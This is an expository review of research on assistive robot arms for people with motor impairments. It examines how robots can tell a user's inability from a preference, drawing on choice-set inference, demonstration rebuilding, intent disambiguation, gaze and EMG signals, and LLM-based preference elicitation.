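Consistent alternatives use the same first term but penalise changes from one command to the next, so the user holds the stick roughly steady. This reflects how hard it is to move the cup, rotate it and move it again in quick succession.

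The constant λ needs tuning. If it is very small, the alternative hardly differs from the demonstration and the robot learns nothing from it, but if it is very large, the best "alternative" is an arm that barely moves. Jonnavittula and Losey acknowledge that the right settings may depend on the environment.

The inference also depends on whether the alternatives are worse than what the user did. The earlier robot gave "upright" 78% because its choice set held spills of 75% and 100%. Adding one alternative that spills 50% lowers that belief to exactly 50%, because the demonstration becomes the middle option and favours neither reward function. Random noise can easily produce such an alternative, since a small deformation of a tilted path sometimes tilts it less. Leaving out corrective commands will mostly make a spill worse, which may be why the sparse and consistent versions improve on noise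 alone.

Noise can also bring back the original mistake. The formula deforms the arm's path, not the user's commands, so it can include movements the user can't make. The person in the earlier example fetched cups for a month without ever tilting the wrist, perhaps because the tilting mode takes too many breaths to reach. If a noisy alternative tilts the wrist a little, the robot assumes the user could have tilted it and chose not to. With the same numbers as in the coffee example and a tilt worth 0.25 either way, the probability of "dislikes tilting" is 78% after one cup and 98% after three. Deforming the commands instead, and only in modes the person has used, would avoid this, because the robot would then have no evidence about tilting either way.

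The other two kinds of alternative also make assumptions about the body. Holding a stick steady is easy for most people but may be impossible for someone with a tremor. A long, even puff may be harder than several short ones for someone with weak breathing muscles. For these users, a "simpler" movement may not be in the choice set.

### How well it worked

Jonnavittula and Losey first tested the method on simulated people with different values of β. Each simulated person faced a limit of some kind:

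- In one task, the person steered a point towards a goal and wanted to avoid lava, but could see only a short distance around the point.
- In two others, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, the simulation restricted how often the person could change their input, to imitate human reaction time.
- In the last, the person had to get three race cars through an obstacle course but could control only one at a time, much as a user with control modes can move only part of an arm.

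The researchers compared four robots. One knew the true choice set, one assumed that the person could give any demonstration, one used only noisy alternatives, and one used all three kinds of alternatives. The robot that assumed unlimited ability was overconfident, and the two with small choice sets were cautious. The robot that used all three kinds inferred what the simulated people wanted, even though their demonstrations were poor. In each task, though, it only had to choose among a few reward functions that the researchers had written by hand.

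In the human study, ten Virginia Tech students, aged 22 on average, steered a seven-jointed Franka Emika arm with a two-axis joystick. They gave three to five demonstrations of each of three tasks, which the researchers designed so that nobody could do them properly. The first was to drop rubbish in a bin behind an obstacle. The arm needed to rotate around it, but participants could control only the gripper's position. The second was to stack a marker while the system added random noise to the arm's motion. The third was the coffee task, in which moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup.

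This time the robot estimated a weight for each of several known features of the movement, such as the angle of the cup, instead of choosing from a short list of reward functions. The researchers measured the error in these weights and the regret of the path that the robot then planned. The robot that assumed participants had unlimited ability learned to reproduce their flawed demonstrations, and noisy alternatives alone were not enough to reveal what the participants wanted. The full method had lower error and regret than either, and the students rated it higher in a survey that covered how well the robot had learned their objective and whether they would trust it (p < 0.01).

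These results show that the method can compensate for a limit that prevents everyone from doing what they want. But the demonstration fell short of the goal in every task, so a method that always assumes a shortfall will do well on these tasks. The study did not test how the method handles people who demonstrate exactly what they want.

### When the user meant to pour

An able user might pour coffee from the cup into a flask and stop with a quarter left, to keep the grounds out. The robot's recording would be the same as before, with 75% of the coffee poured out. This user could have poured out any amount, so the calculation with five options is the right one, and it gives "spill" 92%. With the small choice set, the robot gives "upright" 78%, rising to 98% after three flasks. It may then keep the cup level when the user wants it to pour.

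| Robot's choice set | "Upright" after one demonstration | "Upright" after three |
|---|---|---|
| Spills of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% | 7.6% | less than 0.1% |
| Spills of 75 and 100% only | 78% | 98% |

The top row is right only for the able user, and the bottom row only for the limited user. The robot cannot tell from the recording which row to use.

It helps a little to give the robot a third reward function, "pour out three-quarters", whose value falls as the amount poured moves away from 75% in either direction. If all three functions start out equally likely, the robot with five options assigns the new one a probability of 73% after a single demonstration. The robot with two options assigns 44% each to "upright" and "pour out three-quarters". Both functions give a 75% spill a higher value than a 100% spill by the same margin, and they differ only over smaller spills, which this robot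 has left out of the choice set. The tie is still useful because it would give the robot a reason to ask. With only the original two functions, the robot cannot represent what the user wants and becomes confident of something else.

Jonnavittula and Losey's preference for underestimating therefore makes most sense when the robot already has evidence that the user is struggling. *Teaching Robots using Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024), a Virginia Tech dissertation, applies the same cautious strategy to households where people may lack the expertise or patience for perfect demonstrations and give no corrections afterwards. It uses a different method when demonstrations are good and corrections are plentiful. The able coffee-pourer would also need some way to correct the robot.

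### Does the caution survive an imperfect user?

The first three propositions rely heavily on the assumption that the user is perfectly rational. Under that assumption, the robot can never rule out the true reward function, because the user always picks the best available option. A real user sometimes picks the second best. In the pouring example, the best option under "spill" is to empty the cup completely, so a perfectly rational user who wanted to spill would never stop at 75%. With β at 5, a user who wants to spill stops there one time in five, and the robot with the small choice set takes this as evidence for "upright".

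The link between underestimating and caution breaks down as well. Suppose an able user with all five options spills exactly half. An ideal learner that knows the choice set gives "upright" and "spill" 50% each, which is the highest possible entropy, 1 bit. Now suppose the robot's choice set includes only spills of 50, 75 and 100%:

- under "upright", the probability of a 50% spill is 12.2 ÷ (12.2 + 3.5 + 1) = 73%
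- under "spill", it is 12.2 ÷ (12.2 + 42.5 + 148.4) = 6%

The robot assigns "upright" a probability of 92%, with an entropy of 0.39 bits. It has underestimated the user and is much more confident than the ideal learner, so it is risk-seeking by Jonnavittula and Losey's definition. The first proposition doesn't cover this case, because no perfectly rational user with either reward function would spill half. A user with β = 5 would do so about 6% of the time.

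This happens because removing options always raises the probability of the demonstration, but by different amounts under different reward functions. If the user is perfectly rational, the probability can only change from 0 to 1. With a finite β, removing the options that spill 0% and 25% multiplies the probability by twelve under "upright" and barely raises it under "spill".

The proof has a smaller gap even for a perfectly rational user. It shows that underestimating what the user can do leaves the same number of possible reward functions or more, but this means higher entropy only if those functions were about equally likely beforehand. For example, if two reward functions with prior probabilities of 1% each remain, adding back a third with a prior of 98% lowers the robot's entropy.

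So the risk-aversion result doesn't hold in general for a finite β, although the robots with small choice sets were cautious in the four simulated tasks, where β was finite. A designer who relied on that caution to keep a user safe would need to check that it holds for the task at hand.

### Rebuilding the movement

Barsoum and colleagues start from the observation that the interface restricts the user but not the robot. A person using sip-and-puff can move the gripper along only one axis at a time, but a robot working alone can use all six degrees of freedom at once. Their algorithm rebuilds a movement recorded through the interface as the robot could have performed it, without addressing what the user values.

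The recording contains the arm's state at every moment, the control mode, and the distance to the nearest obstacle. The algorithm processes it in three stages.

The algorithm cuts the recording wherever the control mode changes. It discards the moments when the user was only passing through modes to reach another. It also discards any piece shorter than about a second, on the assumption that the user selected that mode by accident. This rule would also remove a deliberate nudge that took less than a second.

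The algorithm next sorts the limits on the motion into three groups to decide which pieces it can merge. Environment constraints come from the surroundings, and the algorithm assigns one to any piece in which the gripper came within a set distance of an obstacle. Task constraints are part of doing the job, and a piece has one if the gripper opens or closes during it. The algorithm attributes every remaining limit to the interface. It never merges a piece that has an environment or task constraint.

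The algorithm merges two neighbouring pieces that are free of such constraints by stretching the shorter one in time to match the longer and combining them into a single movement. It repeats this on the new list until no more pairs can merge.

Suppose a sip-and-puff user moves a cup 20 cm forwards in four seconds, switches modes, and raises it 15 cm in three seconds. Merging these movements makes the cup travel 25 cm diagonally in four seconds. If the user then spends two seconds turning the wrist, the merged movement includes the turn and still takes four seconds.

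### Choice or constraint?

The algorithm uses its knowledge of the interface to decide whether the user chose the order of two movements. Barsoum and colleagues give the example of a demonstrator who moves the gripper along the Y axis (left–right) and then along the X axis (forward–back). On their two-axis joystick, one mode controls both axes. The demonstrator could have pushed the stick diagonally but did not, so the algorithm treats the order as deliberate. It needs no special rule for this, because both movements fall within one piece and it merges only separate pieces. With sip-and-puff, X and Y are in different modes, so the demonstrator could not move diagonally. The order is therefore not evidence of a choice, and the algorithm merges the two movements.

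A filter that smooths out signal noise rounds off the corner in both cases because it has no information about the interface.

As in the reasoning about choice sets, the absence of the diagonal is informative because the joystick user could have chosen it. But the rule protects the joystick user's preferences less often than the example suggests. Of the 15 possible pairs of the gripper's six movements, Barsoum and colleagues' joystick modes combine only three: forward–back with left–right, up–down with one rotation, and the other two rotations with each other. For the other twelve, the algorithm merges the joystick user's movements just as it merges those of the sip-and-puff user. For example, someone who raises a cup well clear of the table before drawing it towards them uses two modes, so the algorithm may turn the lift and the approach into one diagonal.

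The algorithm also takes its choice set from the joystick's specifications, which don't account for the user's physical limits. A joystick allows a diagonal push, but a user with a stiff wrist may manage only one direction at a time. If that user moves along Y and then X, the algorithm again treats the corner as a preference rather than the result of a physical limit.

Merging can go wrong when the order of movements matters to the task. A user who carries a cup to a bowl and then tips it needs the tipping to come second. The only task constraint in this version is the opening and closing of the gripper, so unless the bowl counts as a nearby obstacle, the algorithm could have the robot tip the cup on the way. Merging can also cause collisions, because the algorithm checks distances to obstacles along the user's path, not the merged one. For example, a box 20 cm tall might stand 10 cm in front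 of the gripper. The user raises the gripper 30 cm and then moves it 30 cm forwards, always staying at least 10 cm from the box. If the safety distance is 5 cm, neither movement has a constraint, and the merged diagonal goes straight through the box. Barsoum and colleagues say that richer descriptions of the task and surroundings would allow a fuller test.

### Six everyday tasks

They tested the algorithm on a seven-jointed xArm7 with six tasks modelled on daily life:

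- picking up a cup and setting it down upside-down, as if unloading a dish rack
- pouring cereal from a box into a bowl
- inserting a highlighter pen into a pipe with a few millimetres to spare
- stirring with a whisk
- cutting tofu
- brushing hair

One researcher gave all the demonstrations, with both the joystick and sip-and-puff, stopping after five successes or 20 attempts. With sip-and-puff, pouring succeeded only once in 20 attempts and cutting three times. The team deliberately kept the number of demonstrations low because people with severe impairments could not be expected to give many.

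Rebuilding the joystick recordings shortened them by an average of 26% in time and 11.5% in distance across the tasks. The gains with sip-and-puff were larger, about a third in time and over a fifth in distance, and the path for inserting the pen shrank by half. The best smoothing filter saved no time and shortened paths by at most 3.1% on average. Much of the saving follows from the design, because making two movements at once takes less time than making them one after the other. A faster recording isn't necessarily a better one, so the next test was whether a robot could learn from the rebuilt recordings.

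The researchers used behaviour cloning, which trains a neural network to predict the demonstrator's next movement from the current situation. The trained network is called a policy. For each pairing of task and interface, they trained one small policy on the raw recordings and one on the rebuilt recordings, except for pouring with sip-and-puff, where they had only one demonstration.

| Task | Raw recordings | Rebuilt recordings |
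|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | Succeeded with both interfaces | Failed with both: the arm reached its joint limits |
| Pour (joystick only) | Succeeded | Failed: joint limits |
| Pen in pipe | Succeeded with both | Failed with both: hit the pipe (joystick), missed the hole (sip-and-puff) |
| Stir | Succeeded with both | Succeeded with both |
| Brush hair | Succeeded with both | Succeeded with both |
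| Cut food | Succeeded with both | Succeeded with both |

The policies from raw recordings succeeded in all eleven pairings, and those from rebuilt recordings succeeded in six. Barsoum and colleagues attribute the joint-limit failures to the hardware. They repeated three of the tasks on a Kinova JACO, whose joints can turn many times over, and both kinds of policy succeeded at all of them, including the pen in the pipe. That supports their explanation, but the failures also show a drawback of rebuilding. The arm can follow the path in a raw recording because it already did so while the demonstrator was steering. Once the algorithm has merged the movements, the arm may not be able to reach the new positions, and the present version doesn't check.

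Barsoum and colleagues conclude that their framework improves task performance. Their measurements support this for the speed and length of the recordings, but not for task completion, where the rebuilt recordings were worse on one arm and no better on the other. Lower prediction error did not indicate success either. In the pen task, the networks trained on rebuilt recordings had lower errors than those trained on raw ones, but they were the ones that failed.

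### When a preference looks like a constraint

The algorithm also merges a sip-and-puff user's two movements when the user meant to move along Y before X, perhaps to keep the cup away from a laptop. Barsoum and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

The recordings may contain more evidence about whether the user prefers a particular order of movements than the algorithm uses, because it rebuilds each recording separately and so ignores repetition. Suppose the arm starts in forward–back mode. Moving forwards and then left takes one mode switch, whereas moving left first takes two, one to reach left–right mode and one to come back. A user who keeps moving left first uses an extra breath each time. If a user without a preference would do that in one recording out of five, and a user with a preference would do it every time, three such recordings in a row multiply the odds of a real preference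 by 125. Repetition is much weaker evidence when the preferred order is also the one with the fewest switches.

*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) lets the robot find its own route instead of copying demonstrations made with a mode-switching joystick. Its method, LfCD-GRIP, uses the demonstrations to estimate how far along the task each situation is, and rewards the robot for progress. For situations nobody demonstrated, it estimates progress by interpolating in time between known ones. The robot learned from less data than common imitation methods and finished tasks faster. But the reward depends only on the situation and ignores how the user got there, so a robot looking for the quickest route might pass over the laptop even if the user had avoided it on purpose.

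Rebuilding has one safeguard that estimating a reward function lacks, which is that the algorithm only recombines movements the user made. If someone fetches cups for a month and never tilts the wrist, the rebuilt motion won't tilt it either, but the algorithm won't infer that the user dislikes tilting. However, it can't add movements the user left out. If a sip-and-puff user carries a cup at an angle and levels it at the end, the robot will level it on the way, but if the user never manages to level it, the robot won't either and will spill the coffee sooner.

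## What further evidence separates inability from preference?

In the cup-and-book example, software that accounted for the user's inability to push right still gave "book" and "nothing" equal probability, because the joystick would be idle in both cases. Prompted tests of the user's movements would not distinguish the two, since they measure what the user can do, which the software already accounts for. The software needs some behaviour that this user can produce, and would produce more often when they want the book than when they want nothing.

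The robot can create such a behaviour by changing what the joystick does. Suppose it tells the user that a push to the left, the one push they can make, will now move the arm towards the book. With the same values as before and β at 1, someone who wants the book now pushes left with a probability of 2.718 ÷ (2.718 + 1) = 73%, and someone who wants nothing does so 27% of the time. Starting from 50%, a single push raises the probability of "book" to 73%, and three pushes raise it to 95%. Another idle step would instead raise "nothing" to 73%, because the user could now have pushed towards the book.

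This only works if the user knows about the change. Someone who thinks that left still leads to the cup will tend to leave the stick alone even if they want the book, and software that is sure they know will again take this as a lack of interest. It can guard against the mistake by allowing for the possibility that the user hasn't noticed:

| What a left push does | "Book" after one left push | "Book" after one more idle step |
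|---|---|---|
| Moves towards the cup, as before | 50% | 50% |
| Moves towards the book, and the user certainly knows | 73% | 27% |
| Moves towards the book, with an even chance that the user hasn't noticed | 65% | 41% |

The user's ability matters in the same way. If they are now too tired to push at all, five idle steps under the new mapping raise the probability of "nothing" to 99%, worse than the original 97%. Other sources of evidence have similar weaknesses, because each captures only certain signs of what a person wants, and the person may be unable to give them.

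### Choosing the most revealing mode

A robot with several control modes can also make the user's next command more informative by choosing which mode the user is in. Gopinath (2022) illustrates in *Active Intent Disambiguation, Control Interpretation, and Arbitration for Assistive Robotics* that motion along one axis can separate two goals when motion along another cannot. In the earlier example, only a sideways push distinguished the cup on the left from the glass on the right. Software that is unsure which object the user wants could therefore switch to left–right mode and wait for the next command.

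*Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (Gopinath and Argall, 2020) turns this idea into an algorithm. For each of the arm's movements, the software simulates a command in both directions and predicts how the probability of each goal would change. It multiplies three numbers: the highest probability, the gap between the two highest probabilities, and the sum of the differences between all pairs of probabilities. A forward push leaves the gap between cup and glass at zero, so the product is zero. A left push raises the cup to 92%, so the product is 0.92 × 0.84 × 0.84 = 0.65. The algorithm averages this product with a measure of how quickly the probabilities would diverge if the movement continued to get a score for the command. It adds the scores for both directions of every movement in a mode and selects the mode with the highest total.

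Adding both directions assumes that the user can command both. For someone who wants the glass but cannot push right, left–right mode scores as high as it would for anyone else, although they can only wait in that mode.

The software at least avoids treating the wait as a rejection. When no command arrives, the probabilities it assigns to the goals drift back towards equal, because a user may have stopped through fatigue, impairment or the need to switch modes. But the drift also discards real evidence, such as the idle steps that rightly counted against the cup in the cup-and-book example. Gopinath and Argall compared their method with ordinary Bayesian updating in 500 simulated trials, and both identified the right goal about 87% of the time. However, that score left out the periods without commands, where the two methods differ most.

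Eight people then used a MICO arm to reach for one of five objects, and to pour from a cup and put it down. They steered with a two-axis joystick or a head array and could press a button to request the control mode that would best reveal their intent. The robot blended its own commands with theirs whether or not this button was available. With the head array, participants pressed significantly fewer buttons in total when they could request a mode. With the joystick, they switched modes less often, but the extra presses to request a mode offset this reduction. Tasks took about as long either way, and participants succeeded in 148 of 160 trials with the button and 94 of 96 without it.

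Participants often requested a mode and then left it without moving the arm. Gopinath and Argall suspect that they did not understand how their commands would help the robot. The algorithm also took 2 to 2.5 seconds to choose, and only four of the eight participants found the system user-friendly. Someone may also leave a mode because they are unable to use it. A head-array user who struggles to press the right-hand pad has good reason to leave a mode that requires it, and leaving would not indicate which object they want.

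### Including the user's errors in the choice

Gopinath, Thompson and Argall, in *Information Theoretic Intent Disambiguation via Contextual Nudges for Assistive Shared Control*, replaced the handmade score with mutual information, which measures how much the next sensor reading should reduce uncertainty about the goal:

information(s) = sum over goals g of b(g) × [sum over readings m of P(m | g, s) × log₂(P(m | g, s) ÷ P(m | s))]

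Here s is the gripper's position together with the control mode, and b(g) is the current probability of goal g. P(m | g, s) is the probability of reading m from a user who wants g, and P(m | s) is the average of P(m | g, s) over all goals. The software calculates these probabilities with the input distortion model, so it can account for a particular user's unreliable breath.

In the cup-and-book example, the next input provides no information about "book" versus "nothing" under the old mapping and 0.16 bits under the new one, where one bit would settle the question. If four out of five of the user's left pushes fail to register, this falls to 0.018 bits, about a ninth as much. A mode that is informative in theory may therefore be nearly useless for a particular user, and the software can use the distortion model to detect this in advance.

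The robot and the user take turns. On its turn, if the robot is unsure of the user's goal, it moves the gripper a short way, switches the mode, or does both to reach the nearby situation with the highest score. The score also includes a small penalty for distance from the likely goals. If the robot is confident, it moves towards the inferred goal. The user can wait as long as they like before their first command and hands the turn back by giving no command for 1.5 to 2 seconds, so a pause doesn't count as a loss of interest.

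Nine people tested this with sip-and-puff and a simulated robot that had three or four possible goals. In the comparison condition, the robot used its turns to move towards the most likely goal. Over 432 trials, participants switched modes less (p < 0.01), finished sooner (p < 0.05) and spent a smaller share of the time steering (p < 0.001) when the robot chose revealing situations. Their workload scores did not differ significantly. They felt that the robot worked out their goal faster when it chose revealing situations, but that it was better at helping them move towards the goal in the comparison condition.

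The system cannot tell a puff too faint to register from a pause, so a user who is trying to steer could lose their turn, and they cannot interrupt the robot's turn. The model of the user also assumes that people minimise distance and mode switches, apart from occasional random actions, so someone who steers around a laptop on purpose may look as if they are heading for another object.

### Making mode switches free

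In the tunnel experiment by Herlant and colleagues, some people took the long way round only when switching modes was slow. This suggests another way to separate cost from preference. If a behaviour disappears once the robot removes the cost, the user did not prefer it.

Automatic mode switching is one way to remove the effort of changing modes. For the user who fetched cups for a month without ever tilting the wrist, the arm could enter the tilting mode by itself at the right moment, so that a soft puff is enough to tilt it. If someone who likes tilting would then do so for half of all cups, and someone who dislikes it never would, five cups without a tilt multiply the odds that the user dislikes tilting by 32. The same five cups would be no evidence of dislike if the user could not reach the mode.

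To decide when to switch modes, Herlant and colleagues measured how long people took to change modes and to press a key, then calculated the fastest route to the goal from every point on each simulated map. The best mode at each point is the one the fastest route uses. People steering for themselves were in that mode 93% and 91% of the time on two of the maps but only 73% of the time on the one with two different routes to the goal, so the model is least reliable where people can choose between routes.

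In a further test, the software either switched modes once when the robot entered a new region, leaving the user free to switch back, or forced its own choice again after every action. The researchers report that people were comfortable with the help and felt that the robot changed modes when and where they would have done so themselves. Both versions required the software to know the goal, which it would have to guess in a kitchen. A user who switches back has shown a preference, but in the forced version they can take only one action before the software overrules them. In the version that switches once, a user who finds the switching command too hard will also stay in the robot's mode, and the software cannot tell this from agreement.

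LAMS, a system by Tao and colleagues, does not need to compute a route. It describes the positions of the gripper and the objects in words and prompts GPT-4o, a language model, to choose which movement each direction of the stick should control next. If the most likely movement is the one the user has just made, LAMS takes the second most likely, provided its probability exceeds 20%. When a user corrects the mapping by hand, LAMS adds the correction to its instructions, so it makes fewer mistakes each time.

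LAMS cannot make the change that broke the tie between the book and "nothing", because a left push can only move, turn or roll the gripper left, and moving it right always takes a right push. It also treats a 1.5-second pause as a request for a new mapping, so a user who stops to rest may find that the next push does something else. LAMS learns only from corrections, so if a user cannot operate the manual switch, it will keep offering the mapping that the user was unable to reject.

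### Mappings learned from demonstrations

A different way to fit an arm's movements onto a joystick is to learn the mapping from examples, an approach that Dylan Losey and colleagues call latent actions. The software trains two neural networks on recorded movements. The encoder compresses each movement of the arm into as many numbers as the joystick has axes, and the decoder tries to rebuild the full movement from those numbers:

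error = ‖movement − decoder(encoder(movement))‖²

After training, the encoder is no longer needed. The user's joystick position goes straight into the decoder, which turns it into a movement of the whole arm. If people in the recordings always tilted a cup as they brought it to a bowl, one push of the joystick might do both, and the user would need no mode switches.

This could reveal preferences that a mode-switching user never had the strength to express. But Tao and colleagues point out that such methods usually need many expert demonstrations, and sometimes extra labelling to make the controls intuitive. One attempt to use less human data confused users when the robot learned behaviours they did not expect.

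The choice of demonstrators matters because the decoder can only reproduce movements like those in its training demonstrations. An expert who can move their arms and hands freely may never have demonstrated the wide, slow path that a wheelchair user wants between the cup and their face. No position of the stick will then produce that path, and a robot that later infers preferences from the user's choices may infer that they prefer to have the cup come close. The user can choose only among the movements the decoder can produce, so software that compares their behaviour with everything the arm can do will mistake inability for preference.

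The mapping may also spread the recorded movements over the whole range of the stick. If reaching left and reaching right are mapped to opposite ends of one axis, a user who can only push left can still command only one of them. Training on the user's own demonstrations would not solve this, since they reflect the limits of the user's body and interface. A more promising approach would be to record which joystick positions the user can reach and fit the movements into that range.

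### Where the user looks

Gaze doesn't depend on the hands, and people tend to look at an object before they reach for it. It is also most useful when steering commands provide the least information about the user's intent.

Aronson and Admoni, in *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation*, explain why steering commands are normally enough. If the user follows the Boltzmann model with β at 1, and every input other than the best costs at least R more, the probability that the user fails to give the best one is at most:

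(n − 1) × exp(−R) ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × exp(−R)]

where n is the number of inputs. With three inputs and R at 5, this is 1.3%. The more a mistake matters, the more likely the user is to give the robot the information it needs to avoid one. Control modes break this rule, because the best movement may not be available in any single mode. For the user who cannot push right, the probability of failing to give the best input is 100%, however large R becomes.

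In one experiment, two cups stood to the left and right of the gripper's starting point. People usually began by moving the arm forwards and levelling the gripper, which they had to do for either cup. The robot could have moved sideways at the same time if it had known the goal, but this steering didn't show which cup the person wanted.

Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, twelve people worked from home, controlling the arm in the laboratory through a video link while an eye tracker attached to a laptop recorded their gaze. The software grouped their gaze into fixations, periods of looking at one thing, and matched each one to a cup, a part of the robot or the display of the current mode. A model trained on other people's gaze in a similar task then calculated the probability that the person wanted each cup. The software multiplied this by the probability based on joystick input.

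In 21 of the 47 trials that used both signals, the gaze prediction arrived in the first 20 seconds. In those trials, participants finished sooner (p < 0.008) and steered less (p < 0.02) than with the joystick signal alone. But participants were not randomly assigned to look early, so part of the difference may come from their being more decisive in those trials. Across all trials, adding gaze to the joystick signal brought no improvement, and gaze alone made the task take longer.

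There were two reasons for this. In 35% of the trials that relied on gaze, the participant never looked directly at either cup, perhaps because they remembered where the cups were or could see them out of the corner of their eye. The second reason was that a stray glance could send the arm to the wrong cup. The user then watched that cup to avoid hitting it, which the software counted as more evidence that they wanted it. One participant compared this to "trying to hold onto a slimy eel".

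A missing glance can also reflect inability. Suppose a user who wants the book looks at it 65% of the time, and one who wants nothing does so 25% of the time. If the two cases are equally likely at first, a glance raises the probability that the user wants the book to 72%, and the absence of one lowers it to 32%. But a neck brace may keep the book out of view, or a condition that affects eye movements may make it hard to hold a steady gaze. If the software doesn't allow for this, it can mistake inability to look for lack of interest, just as it can when a user doesn't move the joystick.

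Eight of the twelve participants did not notice that the robot was responding to their eyes. This was convenient because they did not have to do anything extra, but it also meant they could not have known to look at the right cup when the robot misunderstood them.

### Movements the user attempts

A muscle that no longer moves the hand may still respond when the person tries to move. Electromyography can detect this activity through electrodes on the skin. This is the most direct evidence for the cup-and-book problem because it can reveal an attempt to push right that moves nothing, which distinguishes someone who cannot push right from someone who doesn't want to.

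With the values from the original example, someone who wants the book tries to push right 67% of the time, and someone who wants nothing does so 21% of the time. If the sensor detects 90% of attempts, a single detected attempt raises the probability that the user wants the book from 50% to 76%.

Yang, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, tested such an interface over 12 days in the home of a 39-year-old man. A spinal cord injury 19 years earlier had left him with no movement or feeling below the level of the injury, according to the standard clinical scale. He wore a fabric sleeve with 128 electrodes on each forearm to control a wheeled robot with an arm.

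The researchers first asked him to attempt 23 gestures, then chose four wrist movements that produced clearly different patterns of muscle activity, plus rest. Each day he attempted the gestures on cue, and a neural network learned the patterns. His left hand worked well with all five options, at about 91% accuracy. The right hand reached only 77%, so after five days the researchers cut it to three options, and its accuracy in the second week was 98%. Some of that gain comes from having fewer options to tell apart.

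He completed 11 different tasks during the study, including drinking from a cup, wiping his face and positioning a tablet to photograph his aquarium. Fetching a drink from the kitchen took him 738 seconds when he steered everything himself and an average of 517 seconds when the robot also helped with navigation and alignment, but he did only one trial the first way and two the second. His time to drink from a cup without the robot's help fell by about 33 seconds each day.

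The way the signal is filtered could easily reproduce the joystick error. If the network is less than 75% confident about a gesture, the software labels it "Rest", and it acts only when at least 6 of the last 11 predictions agree. Together with some smoothing, these filters cut false commands to 0.5% or less, which is a good reason to use them on a robot that comes near someone's face. But they also give a weak or unusual attempt the same record as no attempt. If software that infers goals treats that record as showing no attempt, five steps with no push and no detected attempt raise the probability it assigns to "nothing" from 50% to 96%.

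Keeping the network's confidence scores would reduce the problem. The system could use the filtered signal to decide whether to move the arm and the unfiltered signal to infer the user's goal. A run of uncertain signals would then be weak evidence that the user was trying to do something.

Signal quality also varied with the man's condition. One day, after a night without sleep, he appeared to miss several cues. The sleeve also shifted on his arm, and the researchers typically retrained the network twice a day. A gesture that the software recognised in the morning might therefore come out as "Rest" by the afternoon. The researchers also removed two options from the right hand, so the man can no longer choose them. If he uses some of the robot's movements less often after that, it may be because they take more effort to reach.

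For people with no usable muscle activity in the forearm, the same attempt may be detectable in the brain. Yang and colleagues note that many brain interfaces need electrodes inside the skull to control a robot continuously. In 2025, Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues instead used scalp electrodes and added AI assistance that helped complete the movement. With the assistance, one participant with paralysis hit targets with a cursor 3.9 times as often and could move blocks with a robot arm, which they could not do without it. These results show that a weak signal can be enough to operate a robot. They are weaker evidence about how much of the intent came from the brain, because the assistance supplied part of it. An attempt that the decoder misses will again look like rest.

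### When every channel is silent

A user who cannot push may still look at the book or try to move, so combining several sources of evidence could help. However, multiplying the probabilities from each source, as Aronson and Admoni do with gaze and joystick, can give badly wrong results when all the signals are missing.

Exhaustion can silence the joystick, eyes, muscles and brain signals all at once. Suppose each silence on its own would make "nothing" twice as likely as "book". Multiplying the four gives odds of 16 to 1, or 94% for "nothing". But if exhaustion caused them all, they are hardly more informative than one, and the odds should stay close to 2 to 1, or 67%. A robot that monitors more channels could therefore become more confident in the wrong conclusion when the user is tired. The software can avoid this by including fatigue as a possible common cause.

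### Asking the user

The robot can also break the tie between "book" and "nothing" by asking whether the user wants the book. If the user answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time, a "yes" raises the probability of "book" from 50% to 95%, as much as three pushes under the remapped joystick. An answer is still behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to it too, but interpreting it requires only the mild assumption that people usually say what they want.

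A poorly designed question can still confuse inability with preference. If a soft puff means yes and silence means no, the robot will interpret a user who cannot manage the puff as saying no. It is safer to give each answer its own signal, such as one puff for yes and two for no, and to treat silence as no answer.

Questions about how a robot should behave are harder because there are many of them. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, ten adults with paralysis watched videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen. They used three methods to give their preferences on how fast the robot should move, how often it should announce what it was doing, and how far away it should stay.

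| Method | What participants did | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Chose a level for each setting in seven situations | 4 min 10 s |
| Pairwise comparison | Picked the better of two options, up to 153 times | Stopped at 30 min, after about 41 comparisons |
| Ordinary language | Commented freely on each phase of the task, in speech or text | 6 min 16 s |

At the participants' pace, all 153 comparisons would have taken nearly two hours. Participants rated commenting in ordinary language far less demanding than the comparisons on every part of the workload questionnaire. Its advantage over filling in the ordinary questionnaire was much smaller. Commenting took two minutes longer, and participants rated it less demanding mentally and physically but slightly higher for effort and frustration. The researchers attribute the higher effort and frustration ratings to one person who had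 just finished the exhausting comparisons.

A language model then sorted each person's comments, along with information about their diagnosis and equipment, into categories that occupational therapists use. From these it wrote rules that gave a default for each setting, exceptions to it and a reason for each. One user's rules might keep the robot at a medium distance, but further away when it approaches from the side where a stroke has left them feeling unsafe. The software converted these rules into chains of yes-or-no questions that a robot can follow. It produced ten versions, and a second language model chose the one with the fewest structural faults.

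This method is relevant to inability because it records the reason for a setting. Someone may want a slow robot because their hands cannot react quickly or because a fast one frightens them. A joystick log or a pairwise comparison could not distinguish these cases, and the difference matters because the first person might accept a faster robot that is easier to stop. Three occupational therapists who reviewed the rules generally found them safe and faithful to what participants had said, and participants were mostly satisfied with the settings.

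The therapists also wanted the system to adjust some settings based on diagnosis alone, before the user had commented. That would save effort, but the robot could make the opposite mistake and treat a user's choice as a limitation caused by their condition.

Short comments remain ambiguous in this method. Comments ranged from 4 to 226 words, and a four-word comment may come from someone who is content or from someone for whom every word is an effort. In either case, the system fills in a default for whatever the person leaves out. The method was tested only with people who could speak or type, and the researchers warn that speech recognition errors could carry through to the rules for people with severe speech impairments.

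Users can also comment only on what they have seen. The videos showed a robot with a person secretly steering its arm, and no robot has yet carried out the resulting rules. None of the three settings concerned how the arm should hold a cup or which route it should take, so nothing in the videos would have prompted the user who never tilted the wrist to mention tilting. Even a direct question might not be enough. The JACO users who often gave up on eating with their robotic arms might have said no if asked whether they wanted a robot to help them eat, because they were thinking of the arm they already had. A better question would first remove the difficulty: "If the arm could do this without any extra commands from you, would you want it to?"

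## How much control do users want to keep?

A user who confirms a goal has told the robot what they want, but not how much of the work it should do. The robot could fetch a book while the user watches, or turn the gripper while the user steers the arm. Two people who want the same book may choose differently, and the same person may choose differently in the morning and the evening. A system tuned for speed alone can also leave people feeling less in control, as in Javdani and colleagues' comparison of hindsight optimization with blending.

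### Users who set their own assistance

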